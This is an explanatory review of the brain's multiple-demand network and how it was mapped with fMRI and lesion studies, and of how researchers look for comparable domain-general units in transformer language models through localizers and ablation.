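# The brain's multiple-demand network and the search for domain-general units in transformer models

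## Which ideas from brain imaging and from transformers does the comparison need?

The multiple-demand (MD) network is a set of regions, mainly in the frontal and parietal lobes of the human brain, that become more active as tasks get harder, across many different kinds of tasks. For example, their activity increases when a person holds more digits in memory, adds larger numbers or has to suppress a habitual answer. Neuroscientists associate the network with effortful reasoning and distinguish it from regions that respond to a single kind of material, such as language.

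Language models now carry out many of these tasks too. Nearly all of them are transformers, neural networks that process text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). The designers of a standard transformer set no part of it aside for reasoning, so if a model contains a counterpart to the MD network, training must have produced it. *The LLM Language Network* (AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues, 2024) looked for one by giving language models the tests that neuroscientists use to find networks in people, and other groups have since tried different methods. This work relies on a few ideas from brain imaging and from transformer research.

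### What a brain scan measures

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures nerve signals indirectly, by tracking blood oxygen. When cells in a patch of cortex work harder, nearby vessels deliver more oxygenated blood, and the scanner detects the change. The rise peaks about four to five seconds after the neural event, according to the review *Magnetic Resonance Imaging to Visualize Stroke and Characterize Stroke Recovery*. Logothetis (2008), in *What we can do and what we cannot do with fMRI*, stressed that the signal reflects the mass activity of a population of cells. It may not distinguish excitation from inhibition, and it does not easily separate task-specific processing from the diffuse chemical changes that accompany attention and arousal. The second problem matters particularly for the MD network because people are probably more alert during a hard task than during an easy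 one.

A scan divides the brain into voxels, small boxes that each yield one number per time point. Many of the relevant studies analyse voxels 2 mm on a side, or 8 cubic millimetres in volume. *A petavoxel fragment of human cerebral cortex reconstructed at nanoscale resolution* (Shapson-Coe, Januszewski and colleagues, 2024) reports about 16,000 nerve cells per cubic millimetre in a piece of temporal cortex surgically removed from an epilepsy patient. At that density, a 2 mm voxel averages over roughly 130,000 cells. Logothetis gave a higher typical density of 20,000 to 30,000, which would put the count between 160,000 and 240,000. Researchers usually also blur the images slightly, which mixes some signal from neighbouring voxels into each one.

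Because of this averaging, a voxel that responds to both arithmetic and a test of spatial memory may not contain any cells that respond to both. Half its cells might respond only to arithmetic and the other half only to memory, and the scan could look the same as if every cell responded to both. Logothetis warned that the standard kind of experiment is likely to miss overlapping networks of cells with different functions.

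### Contrasts, localizers and individual brains

A raw level of activity means little, so researchers measure a contrast, which is the difference in activity between two conditions. *A 3.5-minute-long reading-based fMRI localizer for the language network* (Tuckute, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses a spatial memory task for the MD network. A person watches locations flash in a three-by-four grid, then picks the matching pattern from two options. Eight locations flash in the hard version, two at a time, and four flash in the easy version, one at a time. The grid, timing and button press are the same in both, so subtracting activity in the easy version from activity in the hard version should cancel whatever they contribute.

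The subtraction works only if the extra demand adds a process and leaves the rest of the task unchanged. Neuroscientists call this assumption pure insertion, and Logothetis thought it often fails, partly because most brain processes are highly nonlinear.

A localizer is a short standard test that picks out a brain region for further study by contrasting responses to different conditions. Researchers run it, keep the voxels that respond most strongly (often the top 10% within a broad search area), and then measure how those voxels respond to other tasks. They must use separate data to measure responses to the localizer's own conditions, because the chance fluctuations that helped a voxel get selected would otherwise inflate its measured response.

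One network can have several localizers. Marvi, Hutchinson and colleagues (2025), in *An efficient multifunction fMRI localizer for high-level visual, auditory, and cognitive regions*, found 14 regions in 14 minutes of scanning by playing unrelated sounds and videos at the same time. They identified the MD regions by contrasting spoken arithmetic with spoken stories. The results agreed well with the standard test, but the contrast between arithmetic and stories changes the task's content as well as its difficulty, whereas the grid task changes mainly the difficulty.

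Researchers run localizers on each person separately because functional regions sit in slightly different places in different brains. In *Probabilistic atlas for the language network based on precision fMRI data*, Lipkin, Tuckute and colleagues (2022) overlaid the language maps of 806 adults, marking in each brain the 10% of voxels with the strongest preference for language. Even at the location where the maps overlapped most, only 82% of participants had a marked voxel. A group average therefore mixes language voxels from some people with voxels from other networks in the rest, especially near the borders between regions with different functions.

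### Domain-specific and domain-general regions

A domain is a kind of content or problem, such as language, arithmetic, space or other people's beliefs. A brain region is domain-specific if it takes part in one domain and domain-general if it takes part in many different ones. Neuroscientists had long disagreed about which description fits Broca's area, in the left frontal lobe. Fedorenko, Duncan and Kanwisher (2012), in *Language-Selective and Domain-General Regions Lie Side by Side within Broca's Area*, mapped 40 adults individually and found that Broca's area contains both kinds of region. One patch responded more to sentences than to lists of nonwords and responded little to anything else. The tissue around it responded more to the harder version of each of seven tasks, including arithmetic, spatial memory and the suppression of a habitual response.

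The separation was not perfect. In the rear part of Broca's area, the language patch also responded to the harder versions of a verbal memory task and the Stroop task, a standard test of suppressing a habitual response. In practice, "domain-specific" describes a strong preference, so researchers have to state how strong it is.

Two domain-specific networks serve as comparisons for the MD network. The language network is a set of frontal and temporal regions, mostly in the left hemisphere, that respond selectively when a person understands or produces language. Its usual localizer contrasts responses to 12-word sentences with responses to strings of 12 pronounceable nonwords such as "tuping" and "wornetist".

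The theory of mind network responds when people reason about others' beliefs and wishes. It lies mainly where the temporal and parietal lobes meet and along the midline of the cortex. Marvi and colleagues located its best-known region by comparing brain responses to stories about a false belief (Laura does not know that William has braided her horse's mane) with responses to stories about an outdated photograph (a traffic camera captured a black car that someone later painted red).

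Descriptions of the MD network also use two terms from psychology. Executive function covers the abilities that keep behaviour directed at a goal, including working memory and the control of habitual responses. Fluid intelligence is the ability to solve new problems without relying on learned knowledge. Completing an unfamiliar sequence of shapes requires it, while defining a rare word depends on learned knowledge. Neither term specifies the mechanism behind these abilities. Fedorenko (2014), in *The role of domain-general cognitive control in language comprehension*, reviewed the main proposals about what MD regions compute, from attention to the sequencing of actions, and judged most of them generic enough to fit a wide range of data. The same vagueness affects any search for the network's counterpart in a machine.

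### One token through a transformer layer

After the text "The keys to the cabinet", a good model should give "are" a higher score than "is". The model first turns each token into a list of numbers, which has 4,096 entries in Meta's LLaMA-3-8B. This list is the starting value of the residual stream, the running vector that every layer reads from and adds to. Each token has its own stream. In LLaMA-3-8B, the stream at "cabinet" passes through 32 layers before the model uses it to score the possible next tokens.

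Within a layer, the attention heads act first. A head compares the stream at "cabinet" with the streams at the earlier tokens, gives each a weight, and brings over a weighted mixture of what they contain. One head might in this way bring in the information that "keys" is plural. The feed-forward part then works on each token alone. It consists of thousands of neurons, usually several times as many as the stream has values. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the stream's values, passes the result through a nonlinear function, and adds a fixed vector of its own to the stream in proportion to the outcome. If *h* is the stream as it enters the layer, then

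*h*′ = *h* + (the sum of what the heads add)

*h*″ = *h*′ + Σⱼ *a*ⱼ*w*ⱼ, where *a*ⱼ = *f*(*r*ⱼ · *h*′)

Here *r*ⱼ holds the weights neuron *j* uses to read the stream, *a*ⱼ is the neuron's activation, *f* is the nonlinear function and *w*ⱼ is the vector the neuron adds. Real models also rescale the stream before each reading, and many, including LLaMA, use a slightly more complex formula for *a*ⱼ. A "neuron" here is a simple calculation that only loosely resembles a nerve cell.

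Studies of language models differ in which of these numbers they measure. AlKhamissi and colleagues define a unit as one value of the residual stream as it leaves a layer, an entry of *h*″. LLaMA-3-8B has 32 layers of 4,096 values, which gives 131,072 such units, and the top 1% is about 1,311. In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) instead measured feed-forward neurons, the *a*ⱼ, and took the top 0.1% for each task in six models of 24 to 123 billion parameters.

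The choice of unit affects what a result means. A residual-stream value is a running total of everything that earlier heads and neurons have written to that place in the vector. Because layers only add, its value after layer 11 is its value after layer 10 plus whatever layer 11 adds, so the 131,072 units are 4,096 running totals, each measured at 32 layers. If one of them responds in many domains, a single versatile component may be responsible, or many specialised ones may be writing to the same place. Voxels present the same ambiguity on a larger scale. A transformer neuron's activation is easier to interpret because it is the output of one small computation, but even a single neuron can take part in several features through superposition, in which a model stores more features than it has units.

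In other respects a model is far easier to study than a brain, because researchers can read every value exactly, without blurring or delay. But they still have to run a localizer on each model separately, as they do for each person. Training normally starts from random numbers, so the 2,000th value in one model has no special relation to the 2,000th value in another.

### Ablation and double dissociation

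A brain region or model unit can be active during a task without contributing to the answer, so activity alone does not show that it matters. Researchers test for a contribution by ablation, which means switching off or replacing chosen units and seeing which abilities get worse. The nearest equivalent in people is damage from strokes, injuries or disease, but nobody chooses where that damage occurs or how far it extends. In a model, researchers can choose the units, restore them and try again. AlKhamissi and colleagues also ablated an equal number of random units to check that the harm came from losing the chosen ones.

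Ablation has three common forms, which differ in the following invented example. Han and colleagues paired problems that look almost alike but have different answers, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16. Suppose a neuron's activation averages 3.0 over many texts, but is 3.4 on the first problem and 2.6 on the second.

Zero ablation sets the activation to 0. This removes the neuron's contribution, but the neuron may rarely take that value, so a fall in accuracy can reflect an abnormal state of the model as well as lost information. Mean ablation sets the activation to 3.0, which keeps its usual level and removes only the variation between inputs. Replacement runs the model on 86 + 15 with the value from the other problem, 2.6. If this shifts the model's output away from 101 and towards 102, the neuron helped the model distinguish the two problems.

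Replacement keeps the model closest to its normal working range, but it can miss important neurons whose activation does not vary between the swapped inputs. If a neuron's activation is 3.4 on every addition problem, swapping its value between two of them changes nothing, even if the model could not add without it. Zero ablation would reveal the neuron's importance. Han and colleagues used replacement for their main experiments and got similar results with mean and zero ablation, so their overall pattern probably does not depend on the choice of method.

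If damage A harms task 1 and spares task 2, the tasks may rely on different parts, but task 1 may also just be more fragile, so that any damage harms it first. A double dissociation adds the reverse case, in which damage B harms task 2 and spares task 1. Fragility cannot explain both results. Studies of brain damage found a double dissociation between recognising faces and recognising objects, and Tuckute and colleagues cite it as one reason researchers adopted the contrast of faces with objects as a localizer.

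AlKhamissi and colleagues cite evidence for one half of the pattern in people. Patients with damage confined to the language areas have severe trouble with language, but their arithmetic, general reasoning and understanding of other minds remain largely intact. The other half requires patients who have lost some of their ability to reason but kept their language. Han and colleagues produced both halves in language models. When they ablated the neurons most important for language tasks, the models made grammatical errors but still reasoned mostly correctly. When they ablated the neurons for reasoning about physical situations, the models wrote well-formed sentences but reached wrong conclusions.

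A double dissociation shows that damage to one part can impair one ability and spare another, while damage to a second part does the reverse. It cannot show that either part is domain-general, because damage to a domain-general part should impair many unlike tasks together. Damage to something much more basic, such as the machinery a model needs to read any prompt, should have the same effect.

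## What is the multiple-demand network and how was it mapped?

To show that a brain region is domain-general, researchers have to find it active in many different tasks. Early evidence came from comparing published experiments, at a time when researchers agreed on little about how functions are divided within the front part of the frontal lobes. *Common regions of the human frontal lobe recruited by diverse cognitive demands* (Duncan and Owen, 2000) reviewed the frontal activity that imaging studies had reported for a broad range of tasks and found that quite different demands often activated the same regions.

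Later studies usually take the network's name from Duncan's *The multiple-demand (MD) system of the primate brain* (2010), which described a pattern of frontal and parietal activity common to many kinds of demand, including standard tests of fluid intelligence. Other researchers have given very similar sets of regions different names, including the cognitive control network and the fronto-parietal control system (Camilleri, 2018).

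### Seven tasks in individual brains

Most of the early evidence came from pooling results across studies or averaging brain activity across many people. Because the positions of brain regions vary between people, both methods can create overlap where none exists. If arithmetic activates one patch of cortex in every person and verbal memory activates another a few millimetres away, the averaged activity for the two tasks can overlap, making it seem that a single region serves both. The MD network could therefore have been a cluster of small specialised regions.

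Fedorenko, Duncan and Kanwisher (2013), in *Broad domain generality in focal regions of frontal and parietal cortex*, tested this possibility in individual people. Their earlier study of Broca's area had made it plausible, because a widely reported overlap between language and executive function disappeared when they mapped each person separately. Recordings from monkeys had shown that many frontal and parietal neurons change what they respond to as the task changes, but larger brains tend to have more specialised regions, so the human brain might be organised differently.

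The study used seven tasks, each with an easier and a harder condition.

| Task | Easier condition | Harder condition | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, then a memory check (the localizer) | Sentences | Lists of nonwords | 40 |
| Arithmetic | Add three numbers between 2 and 4 to a starting number | Add three numbers between 6 and 8 | 13 |
| Spatial memory | Remember four locations in a grid | Remember eight locations | 16 |
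| Verbal memory | Remember four digits, shown as words | Remember eight digits | 13 |
| Conflict between digits | Press the button for the odd digit out in "100", where its position matches the button | Do the same for "212", where its position does not match | 15 |
| Conflict between words | The same task with words such as LEFT and MIDDLE, in matching positions | The same words in positions that do not match | 14 |
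| Stroop | Name the colour of the letters in words such as HUGE | Name the colour of the letters in words such as BLUE, half of them in another colour | 14 |

The localizer reverses the usual contrast for the language network, because nonwords are harder to remember than sentences and produce a stronger response in MD regions. Participants recognised 80.3% of the test items correctly after nonwords and 84.5% after sentences, and took about a tenth of a second longer on the nonwords.

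Fedorenko and colleagues searched within 18 large anatomical regions, nine in each hemisphere. For each person, they selected the voxels in each region that responded clearly more to nonwords than to sentences, then measured how those voxels responded to the other six tasks. Most of the regions responded more to the harder condition in at least six of the seven tasks. These regions included the strip just in front of the motor cortex, the rear of the inferior frontal gyrus (the lowest of the three long ridges on the side of the frontal lobe), the supplementary motor area on the lobe's inner surface, the insula and much of the parietal cortex. On average, at least half of the selected voxels in these regions also showed a significant difference individually in the other tasks, so the result did not come from a few unusually responsive voxels. The effect was weaker in the left anterior cingulate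 cortex (on the inner surface of the frontal lobe) and in the part of the middle frontal gyrus nearest the eye sockets.

Harder tasks raised activity in only part of the brain. When Fedorenko and colleagues applied the same procedure to the temporal poles, at the front tips of the temporal lobes, they found only about seven suitable voxels per region in each person. Those voxels did not show the localizer effect again in new data or respond to difficulty in any other task. Earlier work had already shown that the neighbouring language regions respond little to such tasks, and that the default mode network, a set of regions mostly along the midline, becomes less active. A general rise in alertness would probably not produce such a restricted pattern. Extra eye movements may explain part of the response to spatial memory, but the words in the localizer and the Stroop task appeared at the centre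 of gaze.

Each participant did the localizer and at least one of six other tasks, with 13 to 16 people doing each of the six. The voxels picked out by the localizer also responded to each of the other tasks. This is good evidence that averaging across brains had not created the overlap.

### Ten core areas and 17 around them

The 2013 study located the network within large folds of cortex that also contain regions with quite different functions. Assem, Glasser and colleagues (2020), in *A Domain-General Cognitive Core Defined in Multimodally Parcellated Human Cortex*, drew a finer map from scans of 449 healthy adults, nearly all aged 22 to 35. The scans came from the Human Connectome Project, an American effort to chart the brain's connections. A computer program divided each person's cortex into 180 areas per hemisphere, using its thickness, its amount of myelin (the fatty insulation around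 nerve fibres), its activity during tasks and how its signals varied together at rest. The program worked on each brain separately, so the borders could follow individual differences in the size, shape and position of areas.

Assem and colleagues used three contrasts from the project's existing data.

The first task tested working memory with pictures of faces, places, tools and body parts. In the harder condition, called 2-back, participants had to recognise when a picture matched the one shown two pictures earlier, so they had to update their memory with every new picture. In the easier condition, called 0-back, they only had to recognise a target picture shown at the start of the block.

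The second task tested relational reasoning with textured shapes. In the harder condition, participants saw two pairs of objects. They worked out whether the top pair differed in shape, texture or both, then decided whether the bottom pair differed in the same way. In the easier condition, they saw the word "shape" or "texture" and judged whether one object matched either of two others on that feature.

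The third contrast compared spoken arithmetic with spoken stories. Participants heard addition and subtraction problems and chose between two answers, or heard short versions of Aesop's fables and answered a question about the theme. Assem and colleagues included it because earlier studies had found that arithmetic produces activity much like the MD pattern.

For each area, the researchers then averaged activity across the two hemispheres and subtracted the comparison condition from the demanding one. In 27 areas, the difference was significantly above zero in all three contrasts, after a correction for testing 180 areas. The researchers defined the core as the areas whose response was significantly stronger than the average of the 27 in at least two contrasts. Ten areas met this standard, seven of them in all three contrasts. The researchers called the 17 surrounding areas the penumbra.

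The core areas are widely scattered. Five lie on the outer side of the frontal lobe:

- near the frontal pole, at the very front (the area labelled a9-46v)
- in the middle of the lobe (p9-46v)
- further back, towards the motor cortex (IFJp and its neighbour 8C)
- higher up, just in front of the frontal eye field, a region that helps control eye movements (i6-8)

Another region (8BM and the adjoining edge of SCEF) is on the frontal lobe's inner surface, where the two hemispheres face each other. One (AVI) is in the front of the insula, which is cortex folded beneath the frontal and temporal lobes. The other three (IP1, IP2 and PFm) are in the parietal lobe, in and just below a groove called the intraparietal sulcus.

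Most of the surrounding areas lie close to the core, but one is on the inner surface of the parietal lobe and two are towards the back of the temporal lobe. Many earlier studies had reported activity near this temporal site. Assem and colleagues found that spoken arithmetic activated it too, which makes it less plausible that the activity only reflects people looking harder at the pictures in a difficult task. Together, the 27 areas form nine separate patches in each hemisphere.

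With 449 people, even a small difference can be statistically significant, so an area's membership in the network shows that its response is reliable but not necessarily large. The result held up when Assem and colleagues split most of the sample into two groups of 210, keeping family members together. They found 24 of the 27 areas in one group and 25 in the other, with no new areas in either. When they used one average set of borders for everyone instead of individual borders, they found the same 27 areas and four more, probably because signals from neighbouring areas were mixed to some extent.

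The arithmetic contrast is weaker evidence than the other two because arithmetic and stories differ in content as well as difficulty. An area devoted to numbers would respond more to arithmetic even if both tasks were equally hard. The conjunction excludes such an area unless it also responds more to the harder versions of the memory and reasoning tasks. But an area that passed all three tests has shown an effect of difficulty only in the memory and reasoning tasks, which both used pictures, because its stronger response to arithmetic could come from the content. The arithmetic contrast could also wrongly exclude an area that responded equally to arithmetic and stories because both were demanding.

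Any contrast between hard and easy tasks also misses regions that the easy version already activates fully. To look for them, Assem and colleagues compared the easy memory and reasoning conditions with periods when participants only looked at a cross. The easy conditions activated nine of the 10 core areas and several neighbouring areas outside the 27, including the frontal eye field. Some of those neighbouring areas may belong to the network, but the comparison also picks up ordinary seeing and moving, because participants had no pictures to inspect or buttons to press while looking at the cross.

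The network also extends below the cortex. Part of the caudate nucleus, a structure deep in the brain that receives input from much of the frontal lobe, was active in all three contrasts, as were parts of the cerebellum, which lies at the back of the brain beneath the main hemispheres. The cerebellar result was more reliable, with a pattern of activity that correlated at 0.88 between the two halves of the sample, compared with 0.37 for the caudate. Part of the thalamus, a relay structure near the centre of the brain, was active in the memory and arithmetic contrasts but not in the reasoning contrast. However, signals in a similar part of the thalamus rose and fell with those of the core areas at rest, so it is uncertain whether this part belongs to the network.

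### The same task through eyes and ears

In the 2020 data, the only task that used sound was also the only one without a true easy version. Assem, Shashidhara and colleagues separated the effect of the sense used from the effect of the task in *Precise Topology of Adjacent Domain-General and Sensory-Biased Regions in the Human Brain* (2021). They scanned 37 people doing the same memory task with pictures of faces and houses on one day and with sounds, such as a cough, a lion's roar or a bell, on another. Participants compared each item with the one three steps earlier in the harder condition (3-back) and with the one just before it in the easier condition (1-back).

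The visual and auditory maps of hard minus easy were almost identical. The group-average maps correlated at 0.96 across the cortex and 0.98 within the MD areas. Within single participants, whose scans are noisier, the correlation averaged 0.71 and ranged from 0.43 to 0.82. A correlation measures only how similar the two patterns are, so the team also compared the strength of the responses. They found no significant difference between the senses in the effect of difficulty in any MD area, or in the MD parts of the caudate, thalamus and cerebellum.

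Responses differed between the senses when Assem and colleagues compared the easy condition with rest. Of the 56 MD areas in the two hemispheres, 41 responded more to the visual task, even though participants found the auditory one harder. Patches with strong preferences for sight or sound lay just outside several core areas. The MD areas' visual preference appears as soon as a person starts an easy task and does not grow as the task becomes harder, so subtracting the easy condition from the hard one removes it. The extra activity that comes with extra difficulty generalises across the senses.

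Both versions of the experiment required the same mental operation, updating a short list in memory, so the near-identical maps for sight and sound do not imply that maps for memory and reasoning would be equally alike. In the 2020 study, each contrast produced its own profile of stronger and weaker responses across the 27 areas. A contrast's profile correlated above 0.98 between the two halves of the sample, but only at about 0.5 to 0.6 with the profiles of other contrasts.

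### The frontoparietal network at rest

Researchers can also divide the brain into networks by scanning people at rest and grouping areas whose signals rise and fall together, a relationship known as functional connectivity. One such network is the frontoparietal network. It resembles the MD network so closely that the two names are easy to confuse, but the definitions differ. An area belongs to the MD network if it responds to several kinds of difficulty, and to the frontoparietal network if its resting signal rises and falls with those of the network's other areas.

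Assem and colleagues compared their 2020 map with a published set of resting networks based on 337 people from the same project. All 10 core areas fell within the frontoparietal network, although they lie far apart. At rest, their signals were also more strongly correlated with one another than with those of the surrounding areas. The team had defined the core by a statistical cut-off on the strength of task activity, so the separate resting data give some reason to think the core marks a real division in the brain.

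The match was looser outside the core. The frontoparietal network contained 28 areas in the left hemisphere, eight of which were not MD areas, and 22 in the right, four of which were not. Several of the MD areas surrounding the core belonged instead to the dorsal attention network, which is involved in directing attention to places and objects, or to the cingulo-opercular network, which some researchers regard as a second control system. A few belonged to the default mode network, although that network as a whole becomes less active during demanding tasks. Using the resting frontoparietal network as a substitute for the MD network would therefore capture the core, but would include some areas that did not pass the three task contrasts and leave out others that did.

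Mapping resting networks in each person separately gives a finer division. *Organization of the human cerebral cortex estimated within individuals* (2024) distinguished two frontoparietal networks, A and B, and tested 15 people on a memory task with faces, letters, words and scenes. Both networks responded more under higher memory load for all four kinds of material, though network A's response was considerably stronger.

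### Is there a similar network in macaques?

Scans of people cannot show whether single neurons in MD regions take part in many tasks. Researchers can record from single neurons much more easily in macaque monkeys, but they first need to know which regions of the macaque brain correspond to the human network. To look for these regions, Mione, Holm Prins and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive control networks in human and macaque*, scanned 34 people and two male rhesus macaques during versions of the same maze task.

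Participants moved through a grid by shifting their gaze from one point to the next. A goal appeared only briefly at the start, so they had to remember it. At each step, two neighbouring points were open, and the participant had to choose the one that led towards the goal, if either did. The control condition involved similar eye movements but showed no goal and left only one point open at each step. Subtracting activity in the control condition from activity in the maze condition left the activity associated with remembering a goal and choosing a route. People solved mazes of two, four or six steps, while the macaques' mazes always took two.

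In people, the maze task activated all 10 core MD areas and reproduced the network's frontal, insular and temporal patches. Parietal activity spread well beyond the usual MD areas, and much of the dorsal attention network was also active, as one might expect in a spatial task. The results were similar when people pressed buttons instead of moving their eyes.

The macaques showed activity in several places that correspond to parts of the human network, including the upper inner surface of the frontal lobe, the insula and adjacent cortex, a small patch towards the back of the temporal lobe, the caudate and the cerebellum. The outer side of the frontal lobe matched less well. People have several distinct patches there, while the macaques' combined data showed one large patch, mostly in the upper part. Unlike people, the macaques also had strong activity in the cortex that handles touch and movement.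 Mione and colleagues suggest this may be because the animals moved more in the scanner during one condition than the other.

The two animals also differed from each other. Only one showed activity in the parietal lobe, which is a major part of the human network, and only the other showed activity that spread to the lower side of the frontal lobe. Even when Mione and colleagues relaxed the threshold, they found no parietal location active in both animals.

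The statistical tests treated repeated scanning sessions with the same two animals as separate observations, so a significant result shows that the activity was reliable in these macaques but gives little idea of how common it is in the species. Mione and colleagues argue that activity in even one animal counts against a real species difference in that region, since it shows that a macaque brain can respond there. They suggest that factors such as limited data, an easier task or long training could explain the missing activity in the other animal. These explanations are plausible, but a study of two animals cannot distinguish them from ordinary variation between macaques.

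A larger gap in the evidence is that the macaques did only one task, a maze. Regions count as part of the human network if they respond to several different kinds of demand, which a single task cannot show. Mione and colleagues therefore rely on earlier scans of other macaques, which found activity in some of the same regions when the animals had to look away from a target or switch between tasks. The overlap makes a macaque counterpart likely, but it comes from comparing separate studies, much as the first evidence for the human network did. Scanning the same animals on several different tasks would test this directly.

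## Why is the network thought to support effortful reasoning?

The most direct evidence that the MD network contributes to reasoning comes from patients who have lost part of it. Activity in the network during hard tasks is not enough to show that it does any of the reasoning.

### Damage inside and outside the network

Researchers have long linked frontal lobe damage to a loss of fluid intelligence, but the frontal and parietal lobes contain both language and MD regions. Some theorists regard language as the basis of complex thought, so damage to the language regions could explain the loss. In *The multiple-demand system but not the language system supports fluid intelligence*, Woolgar, Duncan and colleagues (2018) tried to separate the two networks in 80 patients with injuries to either the frontal lobes or the lobes behind them, but not both. In 2010 the same group had reported that damage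 to the MD network's frontal and parietal regions predicted a loss of fluid intelligence in these patients, while damage elsewhere did not.

Because a localizer cannot map tissue that a stroke has destroyed, the researchers estimated where each patient's networks had been from scans of healthy people, 63 for the MD network and 220 for the language network. For each voxel, they calculated the proportion of healthy people who showed the relevant response, then added up these proportions across the patient's lesion. A lesion of 10 cubic centimetres in tissue where 60% of healthy people show an MD response would count as 6 cubic centimetres of MD damage.

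They also had to estimate how much reasoning ability each patient had lost, because they had no scores from before the injuries. They used data from 33 healthy people to predict scores on two sets of puzzles from age and a test of learned knowledge, then subtracted each patient's predicted score from the actual one. The predictions accounted for only about half of the variation among the healthy people, so the estimates of loss contain considerable error.

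Patients with more MD damage had lost more fluid intelligence (a correlation of −0.30), while language damage was almost uncorrelated with the loss (0.04). Controlling for language damage left the MD correlation unchanged. A correlation of −0.30 accounts for about 9% of the variation between patients, so other causes could explain much of the rest, even after allowing for measurement error. In the 44 patients with frontal damage, the correlation was −0.26. It reached the usual threshold for significance only on a one-tailed test, which the researchers used because they had predicted the direction.

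The pattern reversed for verbal fluency, in which people name as many words as they can that begin with a given letter. More language damage went with lower fluency (−0.28), but more MD damage did not. Woolgar and colleagues describe this as a double dissociation. However, they had first removed the part of each fluency score that fluid intelligence could predict. If MD damage lowers fluency by lowering fluid intelligence, this adjustment would have hidden the effect. The link between language damage and fluency is more informative, because it shows that the language map was accurate enough to detect a deficit.

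### The case for a right frontal network

A larger study, *Graph lesion-deficit mapping of fluid intelligence* (Cipolotti, Ruffle and colleagues, 2022), reached a different conclusion. It compared 165 healthy people with 227 patients who had damage on one side of the brain, nearly always from a stroke or tumour. Everyone attempted 12 problems from Raven's Advanced Progressive Matrices, each a grid of geometric figures with one missing. Healthy people solved 8.7 on average, compared with 6.5 for patients with right frontal damage and 7.7 for those with left frontal damage. Patients with damage behind the frontal lobes solved about eight, which was not significantly different from the healthy group.

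Of the 176 patients with usable scans, 153 had some MD damage and 23 had none. Those with damage did not score significantly worse, but the comparison was lopsided. The extent of MD damage did not predict scores either, but Cipolotti and colleagues measured extent as the percentage of the lesion that lay inside the network. A lesion of 2 cubic centimetres wholly inside the network would count as 100%, while a lesion of 60 cubic centimetres with a third inside would count as 33%, although it had destroyed ten times as much MD tissue. If reasoning depends on how much of the network survives, this percentage is a poor guide to the expected loss.

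Cipolotti and colleagues' result for the parietal lobe is harder to dismiss. In patients with parietal lesions, they found almost no correlation between the volume of MD damage and the loss of fluid intelligence (−0.06), whereas Woolgar's group had found a strong one in 2010 (−0.65). Both figures are imprecise because Woolgar's group had nine such patients and Cipolotti's had 20.

The "graph" in the title refers to a method for handling a problem in all lesion research. Strokes follow the branching of blood vessels, so they tend to damage certain places together. If only one of these places matters for reasoning, both will still look important. The researchers divided the brain into small cubes and linked cubes that the same lesion had damaged. Each link carried one weight for how often lesions damaged both cubes and another for how badly the patients with those lesions had done on the test,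 given their estimated ability before the injury. A statistical model then sorted the cubes into groups, keeping the two weights in separate layers so that shared damage would not be mistaken for shared function. This model fitted the data far better than one with the weights shuffled between layers.

The groups most closely tied to low scores were on the right side, in the middle and inferior frontal gyri, the strips of cortex on either side of the border between the frontal and parietal lobes, and, weakly, the upper parietal lobe. Cipolotti and colleagues concluded that fluid intelligence depends mainly on right frontal regions, not on a more widely distributed network.

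However, some of those regions contain MD areas, and when the team tested each patch of the MD map separately, damage to one patch in the right frontal lobe did predict lower scores. The study is therefore good evidence that right frontal cortex matters for this test, but weaker evidence that the rest of the MD network does not. Cipolotti and colleagues say their findings do not exclude the MD account.

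The emphasis on the right side may also partly reflect the choice of patients and test. Both teams excluded people with obvious language problems, which probably removed some with large left-sided lesions. Three of the 12 problems produced most of the gap between right and left frontal patients, and all three could be solved by seeing how a pattern progresses across the grid. *The Influence of Fluid Intelligence, Executive Functions and Premorbid Intelligence on Memory*, an earlier study of a smaller group of frontal patients, found no significant difference between left and right frontal patients on its test of fluid intelligence.

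Both studies mapped damage mainly by region, but a network also depends on the fibres between its regions. *Multivariate lesion behavior mapping of general cognitive ability* linked low general ability chiefly to damage in the arcuate fasciculus, a long bundle of fibres that connects the frontal lobe with regions further back. Predictions from this map correlated at 0.42 with the scores of 101 new stroke patients. A lesion that cuts such a bundle could disrupt a distributed network without damaging its cortex, and an analysis of cortical damage alone would miss that disruption.

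Damage to a domain-general network should lower performance on other tasks as well as puzzles. *The relationship between executive functions and fluid intelligence in schizophrenia* summarises several studies of patients with frontal lesions, Parkinson's disease or frontotemporal dementia. The patients did poorly on tests such as sorting cards and joining numbers and letters in alternating order. Once the researchers took account of fluid intelligence, the patients no longer differed from healthy people on these tests, as one would expect if a common process were impaired. They still did worse at multitasking. Smith, Pinasco and colleagues (2022), in *Fluid intelligence and naturalistic task impairments after focal brain lesions*, similarly note that a loss of fluid intelligence linked to MD damage predicts deficits in several classical executive tests but not in a more lifelike task. Frontal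 damage must therefore also impair something that tests of fluid intelligence do not measure.

### Knowing a rule and failing to act on it

Researchers can also check whether MD activity varies with fluid intelligence among healthy people. In *Neural Contributions to Reduced Fluid Intelligence across the Adult Lifespan*, Mitchell, Mousley and colleagues (2023) scanned 252 adults aged 20 to 90 while they picked the odd one out of four panels. Three panels were identical in the easy problems, while in the difficult ones all four differed in many ways and participants had to find an abstract pattern that three shared. Older people scored lower on a separate test of fluid intelligence, by about seven IQ points per decade, and their MD regions responded less to the difficult problems.

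The researchers then estimated how much of the effect of age might pass through the brain response. Let *c* be the total effect of age on the test score and *c*′ the effect that remains when the model also includes the brain response. If *a* is the effect of age on the response, and *b* is the effect of the response on the score at a given age, then

*c* − *c*′ = *a* × *b*

The product was significant for the core MD areas, so the data fit a model in which a weaker MD response explains part of the decline. It was also significant for the wider frontoparietal network, the dorsal attention network and part of the visual cortex, so the result is not specific to the MD network. The result also cannot establish cause, because people who find a problem hopeless may stop trying, and a weak response would then be a consequence of low ability. Mitchell and colleagues reduced one source of confusion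 by using fluid intelligence scores from an earlier session, on average more than a year before the scan, so distraction in the scanner could not have lowered the scores.

A more specific clue comes from goal neglect, in which a person understands and can state a rule but fails to act on it. A patient might repeat the instruction to press a button when a light comes on, see the light, and do nothing. *Task rules, working memory, and fluid intelligence* (2012) describes this as a characteristic failure of patients with major frontal damage. Healthy people with low fluid intelligence show something similar when a task has long instructions. Extra rules can increase their errors on the rules that currently apply, even when they know the extra ones don't.

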